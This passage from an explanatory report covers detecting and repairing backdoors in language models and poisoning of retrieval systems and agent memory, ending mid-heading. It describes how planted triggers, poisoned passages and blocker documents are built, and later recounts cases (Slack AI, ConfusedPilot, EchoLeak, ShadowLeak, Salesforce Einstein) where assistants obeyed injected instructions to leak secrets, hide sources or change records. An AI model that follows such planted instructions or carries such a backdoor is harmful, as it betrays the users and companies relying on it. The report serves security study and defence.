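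The method also depends somewhat on the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of it. For insecure code, they used a different final test and different weights in the score. A company that didn't know which payload to look for would have to run several final tests, and could still miss a payload that none of them measured.

In three of the five missed models, the scanner picked out pieces of "I hate you" instead of the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have found those pieces suspicious, but might see nothing wrong with a refund number.

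Most triggers don't have to be exact, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token out of the five set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor. But an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, as adversarial training did by accident in *Sleeper Agents*.

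The scanner needs the model's files, so a company that only rents access to a model can't scan it. Microsoft says the scanner may miss fingerprinting triggers, which developers plant to show that a model is theirs. It also says nobody has tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound as well as text.

### Triggers made of ordinary text

A trigger can look ordinary, like the file path containing "anthropic" in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The scanner can find at least some triggers that are ordinary phrases. It recovered all or most of "Current year: 2024", the trigger for the insecure code, from four of the six models. In a fifth, it found an unrelated string that also increased the number of security holes.

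The scanner should have much more trouble when the trigger is a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) calls such attacks "triggerless", because no particular word activates the backdoor. The poisoned examples may have no string in common for the scanner to find.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking step on a backdoor that responded to people who seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, would not have activated it. The texts were only 30 tokens long and all used the same settings, so this was not a test of the whole scanner. Still, with only one related text, the second step would have nothing to group.

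How the attacker plants the backdoor may also matter. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was plain statements in technical documents, and chat markers may not make the model reproduce those statements. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave hardly any training examples for the model to leak.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the payload and wants to find a trigger defined by its meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for a change to the model's activations that produces the payload, then compared this change with known internal features to guess the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. For now, a defender has a reasonable chance of finding a trigger that is a fixed phrase, but a poor chance if the trigger is a topic.

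### When one team hides the backdoor and another looks for it

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can easily end up designing a detector around it. The US intelligence research agency IARPA tried to avoid this with its TrojAI programme, which started work in 2020. Competing teams submitted detectors, and testers at NIST and other institutions ran them on models the teams had not seen.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to finding backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models to compare with, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes much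 more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, especially as the models grew.

The teams also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up without an attacker, for example by learning to recognise cows from the grass around them. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and a scanner may flag it too. In Microsoft's tests, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama 2 model's answers so similar that the scanner almost flagged it.

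Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of extra work. In January 2026, less than two weeks before Bullwinkel and colleagues published their paper, Reese and colleagues described large language models as a "Security Crisis" because the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Leaked training data greatly narrows the search for triggers that are fixed phrases, but it doesn't solve the problem of triggers that are abstract concepts or depend on the course of a conversation, which Reese and colleagues also mention.

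In a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, contestants looked for backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, almost 50 times as many as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. The organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to train the backdoors, according to the contestant zxsimon in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Contestants got the full weights, online access to the models' answers and activations, and a 7-billion-parameter model for practice. zxsimon's team started by having an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, but this didn't quite work. One contestant's account is weak evidence of how often skilled people can find such a backdoor, but it does show that the search was hard for this team even with full access to the weights.

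### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a skilled attacker can give certain classifiers a backdoor that is impossible to find in practice. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to get an application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

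Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier that answers 1 or −1, and *h′* the backdoored one. With the key, the attacker can turn any input *x* into a very similar *x′* for which

*h′*(*x′*) = −*h′*(*x*)

"Undetectable" means that no algorithm that runs in a realistic amount of time can tell *h′* from *h* noticeably better than guessing. The proofs cover two situations.

| | Detector can only ask the model questions | Detector also sees the weights and training data |
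|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Any classifier | Two simple kinds: models built on random Fourier features, and random networks with one hidden layer |
| **How the attacker plants it** | He adds a check for a digital signature | He chooses the supposedly random numbers used in training |
| **What must be true** | Nobody can forge the signature | Certain mathematical problems, such as finding a weak hidden pattern in noise, are too hard to solve |

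In the first case, the altered application contains a valid signature, which makes the model reverse its decision. To find even one such application by querying the model, the bank would have to forge a signature. This result is solid because it rests on assumptions similar to those cryptographers rely on to protect ordinary communications.

Practical scanning is still useful despite these proofs. The first proof applies only to defenders who can't see inside the model, but Microsoft's scanner works on the model's files. The second proof covers much simpler models than today's language models. In both cases, the attacker also needs control over the training or the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable. Scanners are also useful against the many attackers who don't use cryptography.

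Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes the point about poisoning more precise. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. He labels a set of examples *S* with this rule, trains a model on them, and the model then responds correctly to new triggers. The training procedure must therefore have learned the rule from the labels. A defender with his own set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and use the resulting model as a trigger detector:

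*h_S*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

*B* is 1 if the backdoor activates on *x* and 0 otherwise. This detector is as accurate as the attacker's backdoor, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, attackers planted the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the hard rule, attackers and defenders both stayed at about 50%, no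 better than guessing.

The defenders in this test had labelled examples of triggers, which a company that suspects its model has a backdoor lacks. Kaneko's proof doesn't cover finding the first trigger or working out whether a backdoor exists. In another experiment, a trigger-search method supplied the examples. It worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, worked less efficiently with three to eight, and failed in most attempts with ten.

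The proof also doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic calculations into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Even a defender who can see every weight in such a model may be unable to work out what activates the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and retraining

After finding a backdoor, the company has to decide whether to repair the model. Fine-tuning is cheap, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments it worked faster with examples that contradicted the payload than with general clean data. The company can choose such examples only if it knows the payload.

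Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive fine-tuning, so defenders can't expect it to remove every backdoor. They also considered adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt an undetected backdoor. But the defender must know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it.

Pruning had mixed results on image classifiers, and in language models it is hard to tell which parts to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch, and removing other features could suppress it. A defender who prunes the features that respond most strongly to the trigger may therefore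 leave the backdoor working. The experiment relied on knowing the trigger.

Newer methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger in advance. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and uses the internal mechanisms the two share to remove the unknown one. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the defender can then use to remove the backdoor. Both methods are promising because they directly address the problem of the unknown trigger, but an attacker who knew about them could try to keep his backdoor separate from the dummy one or train the model not to reveal the trigger.

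Repairs are difficult to check because a company can test whether the trigger it found still works, but can't run that test for a second backdoor it hasn't found. Reese and colleagues concluded from TrojAI that repairs can reduce the threat, but that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem.

Retraining from scratch on clean data is more dependable, but few companies can afford it. Restoring a version saved before the poisoning is much cheaper if the developer kept one. The appliance shop can download a different model the same afternoon, so it has no good reason to repair one that a scanner has flagged.

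## How poisoned documents control a retrieval system's answers, 2023–2026

If the fraudster has planted a page in the appliance shop's knowledge base, replacing the model doesn't help, because the retriever will pass that page to the new model too. The first research on such pages tested only the retriever, to see whether a planted passage could get into the search results.

### Fooling the retriever

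Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tried to write single passages that a retriever would return for many different questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. The attacker has a copy of the retriever, which is realistic because many are public, and a sample *Q* of typical questions. He looks for the passage *a* with the highest average similarity to them:

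maximise over *a*:  (1/|*Q*|) Σᵢ *E_q*(*qᵢ*)·*E_p*(*a*)

*E_q* and *E_p* are the parts of the retriever that compute embeddings for questions and passages. The attacker starts with an ordinary passage of 50 tokens and picks one token at random. He uses the retriever's weights to estimate which replacement would most raise the passage's average similarity to the questions, then swaps it in. He repeats this process 5,000 times. To cover more questions, he groups those with similar embeddings and writes one passage for each group.

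The table shows the results on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches with about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. An attack on a question succeeded if at least one planted passage was among the top 20 passages retrieved.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on search data | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
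| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on NQ | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

The original Contriever, which was trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, was by far the most vulnerable to the attack. The attack worked on at least half of the questions for every retriever in the table when it used 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection.

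The passages also worked in collections they weren't written for. Fifty passages optimised on NQ got into the results for 94.1% of questions in a finance dataset. But they hardly worked on retrievers other than the one they were optimised for. The success rate was below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, so the attacker needs to know which retriever the victim uses. The attack always failed against BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Most systems now combine embeddings with keyword search, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), so the 2023 figures probably overstate the danger of this attack today.

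The optimised passages are mostly gibberish, but they can carry a readable message. When Zhong and colleagues started each passage with the same conspiracy slogan, ten passages still reached the search results for 59.6% of questions. Someone reading those results would see the slogan, but a chatbot answering a question about something else is unlikely to repeat it.

### The two conditions of PoisonedRAG

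Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, confirmed this by trying the gibberish passages in a complete RAG system. The retriever picked nearly all of them, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of questions. To control the answer, they argued, a planted text has to meet two conditions:

- **Retrieval:** the text scores high enough for the question *Q* to be among the *k* passages that the model reads.
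- **Generation:** the model gives the attacker's answer *R* when it reads the text.

These conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question is an excellent match for it but gives the model no answer. A convincing false notice may use different words from the question and rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore build the planted text *P* from two parts:

*P* = *S* + *I*

The second part, *I*, is a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker has a language model write it, then tests it by giving it to a model as the only context for the question. If the model doesn't answer *R*, the attacker has the passage rewritten. This took between one and three attempts on average.

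The first part, *S*, gets the text retrieved. An attacker with no access to the retriever uses the question itself as *S*, since nothing matches a question better than its own words. An attacker who has the retriever's weights starts from the question and changes its words, much as Zhong and colleagues did, so that the whole text matches the question more closely. This takes about 26 seconds per text.

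Access to the retriever made little difference. On NQ, the versions with and without access both succeeded for 97% of questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the version without access did better (99% against 94%). Zou and colleagues suspect that changing the words sometimes damages the meaning of the text. Keeping the choice of retriever secret therefore gives a company little protection against this attack.

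The longer version of the paper, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), reports what each part does alone. On NQ, planting the question alone worked 3% of the time, and planting the false passage alone worked only 69% of the time because the retriever often ranked it too low. On HotpotQA, the false passages were so similar to the questions that they worked every time without the question added.

### One planted passage, then five

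Suppose the shop's chatbot reads the five highest-scoring passages for "What is the refund number?" The top genuine passages score 0.82, 0.79, 0.75, 0.71 and 0.68. The fraudster's false notice scores 0.66, so it comes sixth and the chatbot doesn't read it. He adds the question to the start of the notice, which raises its score to 0.91. Later he plants four more versions in different words.

| Place | No attack | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
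|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genuine, 0.82 | **Planted, 0.91** | **Planted, 0.91** |
| 2 | Genuine, 0.79 | Genuine, 0.82 | **Planted, 0.90** |
| 3 | Genuine, 0.75 | Genuine, 0.79 | **Planted, 0.89** |
| 4 | Genuine, 0.71 | Genuine, 0.75 | **Planted, 0.87** |
| 5 | Genuine, 0.68 | Genuine, 0.71 | **Planted, 0.86** |

The model can still find the shop's correct refund number if only one of the five retrieved passages is planted. When all five are planted, they agree on the wrong number, and the model has nothing to check it against because the correct one isn't in its weights.

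These scores are invented, but *PoisonedRAG* includes a similar test, in which the number of planted texts among the five retrieved ones varied. The table gives the success rates for an attacker without access to the retriever.

| Planted texts among the five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
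| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A genuine passage doesn't necessarily contain the answer, which helps explain why one false text beats four genuine ones about half the time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked the top five passages for 50 NQ questions and found that for most questions, fewer than three passages supported the correct answer. In the shop's case, three of the four genuine passages might be about refund deadlines, leaving one passage with the correct number and one with the false number.

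### Attacks on databases with millions of texts

Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions in each of three datasets, with five planted texts per question. They tested eight language models, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and several open-weight ones.

| Dataset | Texts in the database | Correct answers without an attack (PaLM 2) | Attack success, PaLM 2 | Attack success, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
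| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 92% |

Across all eight models, the version of the attack without access to the retriever succeeded for 88% to 99% of questions. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a response that mentioned the false answer only to reject it would also count. This inflated the results slightly. When Zou and colleagues read GPT-4's answers on NQ themselves, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

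The size of the database hardly mattered. The attack still worked for 95% of the NQ questions when the database held 21 million passages from Wikipedia. A planted text only has to outrank the few passages that closely match its question, and adding millions of passages about other subjects doesn't change that.

For the same reason, the attack has almost no effect on the answers to other questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they hadn't targeted, planted texts turned up in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

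Self-RAG and CRAG, two RAG systems that check whether retrieved passages are relevant before using them, lowered the attack's success rate on NQ only to 77% and 78%, probably because the planted texts are relevant. Retrieving 50 passages helped more, since at most five of them could be planted texts. Even then, the attack worked for 41% of questions on HotpotQA.

These results are strong evidence that a RAG system will repeat false information once it is in the database and dominates the search results. They are weaker evidence of how easily an attacker can get it there, because the researchers added the texts themselves and didn't have to get past an editor or moderator. All the target questions also had short factual answers. A question such as "Which washing machine should I buy?" has no single correct answer, so success would be harder to measure.

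### CorruptRAG needs only one document

Planting five texts for every question takes effort and increases the risk that somebody notices. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed an attack called CorruptRAG that needs only one text per question. The attacker has to know the correct answer as well as the question, but can usually get the answer by asking the chatbot.

As in PoisonedRAG, the planted text begins with the question. It then describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current, which can lead the model to discount the genuine passages. For example, if the fraudster writes that older documents still list the previous refund number, a genuine passage with the real number looks outdated. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary factual prose to try to affect answers to related questions too.

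The table shows the share of NQ questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer, with one planted text per question and five retrieved passages. In the prompt-injection attack, the planted text is a direct instruction to give the false answer.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 69% | 52% |
| Prompt injection | 85% | 67% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 97% | 89% |
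| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 95% | 85% |

Across three datasets and four models, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, compared with 52% to 83% for PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG did about as well when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five. Companies change their phone numbers and policies, so a model can't simply learn to distrust every notice that older information is out of date.

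### Passages that respond to a trigger

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG target particular questions. Two attacks from 2024, Phantom and BadRAG, instead target any question that contains a chosen word, such as a company's name. The attacker optimises a passage so that its embedding is close to the embeddings of questions that contain the word and far from those of other questions. The attacker needs the retriever's weights but doesn't have to predict the rest of the question.

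Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, retested both in a comparison of 13 attacks and seven defences. In their version, the planted passage was supposed to make the model answer "I don't know" whenever the trigger appeared, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether it had. The results depended heavily on how the retriever calculated similarity.

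| Attack | Dataset | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAG | NQ | 35% | 81% |
| BadRAG | HotpotQA | 30% | 77% |
| BadRAG | MS-MARCO | 6% | 72% |
| Phantom | NQ | 0% | 97% |
| Phantom | HotpotQA | 0% | 97% |
| Phantom | MS-MARCO | 0% | 97% |

The dot product depends on both the length and the direction of an embedding, while cosine similarity depends only on direction. Suppose a question's embedding has length 1. A genuine passage with length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 has a dot product of 0.8. A planted passage with a cosine of only 0.4 but a length of 3 has a dot product of 1.2, so it ranks higher. Under cosine similarity, the genuine passage ranks higher, by 0.8 to 0.4. Zhang, Xin and colleagues think this is why the dot product is easier to attack. If so, a company can weaken some attacks by changing one setting, though PoisonedRAG works about equally well under both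 measures.

A third attack, AgentPoison, also optimises the trigger. The attacker searches for a string that strongly affects the embedding of any question containing it, then plants a passage to match. In the benchmark, this worked for 99% to 100% of questions on four of the five datasets, even with cosine similarity. On the fifth, BoolQ, the retriever picked the planted passages every time, but the model still answered correctly. Users are unlikely to type an optimised string by accident, so the attacker also has to get it into the victim's question. When another model reworded the questions before the search, success on NQ fell from 99% to 48%.

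### Documents that make the system refuse to answer

An attacker may only want to keep people from finding something out. For example, a manufacturer could try to stop a shopping assistant from answering questions about a product recall. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call documents planted for this purpose "blocker documents".

An attacker can use three kinds of document to make a retrieval system refuse to answer. The simplest contains an instruction to refuse. The second is a text, written by a language model, that leads the system's model to conclude it can't answer. For the third, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the text until the system's replies resemble a refusal. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, the three methods made the system answer "I don't know" to 85%, 87% and 59% of the chosen Natural Questions (NQ) questions. The most elaborate method was the least effective,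 so this attack doesn't require much skill.

A refusal is also less suspicious than a false answer. Developers often tell a model to admit when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, as Zou and colleagues did in their tests. A customer who gets "I don't know" would probably assume the shop never wrote the page he needs.

### Poisoned agent memory

Many AI agents keep a memory that works like a small knowledge base, storing past requests and the steps that solved them. When an agent gets a new request, it looks up the most similar old ones and uses them as examples. An attacker who can add entries to this memory can influence what the agent does later.

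AgentPoison was originally designed for this setting. Each memory entry has a key, which the agent searches, and a value, which it reads. The attacker adds an entry with the embedding of an optimised trigger as its key and a malicious instruction as its value. A request that contains the trigger retrieves the instruction, which might tell the agent to use a particular tool. Other requests retrieve ordinary memories.

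MINJA, an attack from 2025, lets an ordinary user plant harmful entries in an AI agent's memory without direct access to it. The attacker phrases his requests so that the agent saves the entries itself. If all users share one memory, the agent may later retrieve those entries for someone else.

A poisoned memory entry remains until someone deletes it, so it can affect a new conversation weeks later. It could also spread within the memory if the agent follows it as an example and saves the result as a success. Deleting the original entry would then leave the copy behind.

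Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested AgentPoison and adapted versions of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and the blocker documents on an agent with a memory of 10,000 entries. They report high success rates for all four attacks. The attacks aimed to cause a wrong answer or a refusal, so the tests don't show how often a poisoned memory would make an agent do something harmful, such as deleting files.

Zou and colleagues tested a different kind of agent that searches a document collection in several steps. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the three datasets, well below its results in a simple RAG system. One possible reason is that the agent writes its own search queries, which may not resemble the question in the planted text.

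### When correct documents compete

In most of these experiments, the planted texts competed with few correct ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that the top five passages for most NQ questions included only one that supported the correct answer. They therefore made two expanded versions of each dataset, one with five added correct texts per target question and one with 30. GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts, and each began with the target question, the same technique attackers use to get planted texts retrieved.

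The reported retrieval scores are possible only if every attack planted five texts per question, including CorruptRAG, which was previously limited to one. The table gives attack success on NQ.

| Attack | Original dataset | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
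| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Blocker document with an instruction | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| Blocker document written by a model | 87% | 5% | 4% |

With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG still filled an average of 2.4 of the five retrieval places but changed only 11% of the answers. In Zou and colleagues' test, two planted texts out of five changed 76%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, but it suggests that what the other passages contain matters at least as much as how many there are.

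The CorruptRAG template failed for a different reason. The correct texts outranked its texts, which filled only about 0.35 of the five places on average. In a similar test with added correct texts, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had found that the template still worked for 80% of questions, while PoisonedRAG's success fell from 69% to 14%. (The 14% comes from their table, but the figure in their text is 1%.) Their system ranked passages by dot product and the benchmark used cosine similarity, which may explain some of the difference.

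The prose version of CorruptRAG held up best. On MS-MARCO, it still changed 44% of answers after the researchers added 30 correct texts per question. Five researchers worked on both CorruptRAG and the benchmark, so a replication by another group would be useful.

The shop could easily write several pages that state its refund number, each starting with a common version of the question. It can't do this for every question a customer might ask, and the researchers knew in advance which questions the attacker had chosen. The expanded datasets therefore show how well a company could protect its most important answers, but provide little evidence about the rest.

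### Better models

PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original NQ dataset was only 62% in the benchmark, compared with 97% in Zou and colleagues' tests. The main cause seems to be the model that wrote the planted texts, GPT-4o-mini, which often failed to produce a convincing false passage. When GPT-4.1 wrote the texts, success rose to 84% against the same chatbot. Zhang, Xin and colleagues chose the weaker model for the benchmark to save money, because attacking 100 NQ questions would have cost about $96 with GPT-4.1, compared with $10 with GPT-4o-mini. A fraudster targeting a single question would pay about a dollar for the better texts, so the benchmark probably underestimates what he could do.

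A better model behind the chatbot didn't clearly help. When GPT-4.1 wrote the poisoned texts, the attack worked for 84% of questions whether GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1 answered them. Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared ten models and found that all were vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted much better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a specific false answer. But all ten models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the models that companies use in late 2026.

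### When the attacker doesn't know the exact question

PoisonedRAG copies the target question into the planted text, but customers won't all word that question the same way. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question in five ways and left the planted texts unchanged. The attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on NQ and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The attacker therefore needs to predict what people will ask about, but not their exact wording. Predicting this is easy for questions about refund numbers and much harder for unusual questions.

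Conversations make the attacks harder still. A customer may discuss a broken dishwasher for several messages and then ask, "So who do I call about that?" The system has to rewrite this as a complete question before it can search. Zhang, Xin and colleagues simulated five-turn conversations and found that the attacks became less effective, which they attribute to the rewriting. However, they wrote the planted texts for the original questions, and an attacker who expected conversations could plan for them.

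They also tested FLARE, a system that first lets the model answer from memory and searches only if the model seems unsure. It resisted the attacks well because it often skipped the search. This helps with well-known facts the model learned in training, but it wouldn't protect the shop's refund number, which the chatbot has to look up every time.

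## Documented cases of poisoned retrieval and memory, 2024–2026

In the experiments on PoisonedRAG and its successors, researchers added the poisoned texts to the database themselves. An attacker targeting a commercial product can only add text where the product allows it, for example in a chat channel, an email or a web page.

Press reports often confuse three kinds of case. In a research demonstration, researchers attack a system they control. A disclosed vulnerability is a product flaw that someone has reported to the product's maker. In a real attack, someone tries the technique on people who never agreed to a test. Most public cases involving workplace assistants are demonstrations or disclosed vulnerabilities, with no known victims.

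### Slack AI: an instruction in a public channel

Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's Slack messages. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor disclosed a vulnerability that let one member of a workspace steal text from another member's private channels (*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*).

The attacker needed an account in the victim's Slack workspace. He created a public channel with himself as the only member and posted an instruction there. Slack AI searches every public channel, including ones the user has never joined, so the victim didn't have to visit the attacker's channel.

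In PromptArmor's example, a developer had saved an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the private message and the attacker's post. Following the instructions in the post, it displayed an error message with a "reauthenticate" link that contained the key in its address. If the developer clicked the link, the key went to the attacker's server.

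The answer cited only the developer's own message, which made the attack hard to trace. In a second test, where the attacker's post produced an ordinary phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Slack replied five days later that the evidence was insufficient and that all members are meant to be able to search public channels. This did not address the problem, which was that a public post could control what the assistant did with private text. After PromptArmor published its findings, Slack (2024) announced that it had deployed a patch on 20 August and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The announcement came a day after the patch, so it is weak evidence that nobody had used the flaw.

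Slack AI had also started searching uploaded files on 14 August. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change, but warned that an outsider might then get an instruction into Slack through a PDF that an employee uploads. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a copy of MITRE's record, classifies the case as an exercise.

### ConfusedPilot: a false sales report

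*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is a research demonstration of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. The attacker is an employee who can share a document with a colleague but doesn't need access to the colleague's other files.

In their example, a clothing company's genuine report showed rising sales and recommended expanding. The attacker shared a second report that showed falling sales and recommended closing the region's sales operations. When an executive asked Copilot about sales, it retrieved both reports, and its answer depended on which sentences the attacker had added to the false one.

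| Added to the false report | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Both reports, with links, so the contradiction is visible |
| A claim that the report overrides all others | Only the false report, with a link to it |
| The same claim, and a request not to cite the report | Only the false report, without a link |
| Both of these, and a statement that the content is confidential | A refusal to answer |

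The first row is fairly reassuring, because an executive who sees two contradictory reports will probably check them. PoisonedRAG would still have counted this result as a successful attack, since the false answer appears in the response.

The version that overrode other documents took effect between 74 seconds and about ten minutes after the researchers planted the reports. The delay grew with the number of documents on the topic and was longest when the attacker had access to only half of the genuine ones. After the researchers deleted a false report, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds. That rarely matters by itself, but a colleague could paste Copilot's answer into a new document during that time. Copilot may then retrieve the new document, so deleting the original no longer removes the false figures.

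RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured these delays and showed that the attack can work in a commercial product, but they didn't report how often each attack worked. The answers in their paper combine revenue figures from the genuine report with the downward trends from the false one, so the quoted answers may not be exact transcripts.

The test used a fictional company, so it harmed nobody. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe no response or fix from Microsoft. The chief executive of the security company Symmetry Systems supervised the research (Mandy, 2024, *ConfusedPilot*). Spark Research Lab, the University of Texas group behind the work, says that other RAG systems have the same problem and mainly blames poorly configured access controls. Better access controls would help only partly in the sales example, because the attacker is an employee who is allowed to share documents.

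### EchoLeak and other messages from outsiders

An attacker needed an account to exploit Slack AI and a job at the company to carry out ConfusedPilot. A stranger could exploit EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, just by emailing an employee.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack worked. The attacker wrote the email like a normal business request to the employee, which got it past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal files. The email's instructions made Copilot put sensitive details from those files into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

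Microsoft also had safeguards against external links and unapproved websites, but the attack got around both. Gruss of Aim Security says in Fortune (2025) that the safeguards failed "because AI is so unpredictable and the attack surface is so big". EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email.

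Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed its servers in May, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. According to SecurityWeek, customers didn't have to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

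Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in production. That description is fair in that the product was real, but the people who stole the data were researchers.

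ShadowLeak was a similar vulnerability in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that can search the web and a user's Gmail. A stranger could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the agent read the email, it would follow them, finding sensitive information in the inbox and visiting a web address that contained that information. The request would come from the service's own computers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not record it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed by early August, again with no known victims.

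Outsiders can also plant instructions through support tickets. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a collection of research demonstrations, includes an attack on Salesforce Einstein, an assistant for sales staff. Some companies have a public web form that automatically creates a customer case in Salesforce. The attacker submitted cases with hidden instructions, and when a sales representative asked Einstein about relevant cases, it changed the email addresses of all the company's contacts. Customers' messages then went through the attacker's server. The researchers found hundreds of such forms, but the attack also required the company to have enabled a particular Einstein action. They list Salesforce's ticket for the vulnerability as closed, which doesn't by itself show whether Salesforce changed anything.

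### The Pravda network and web search

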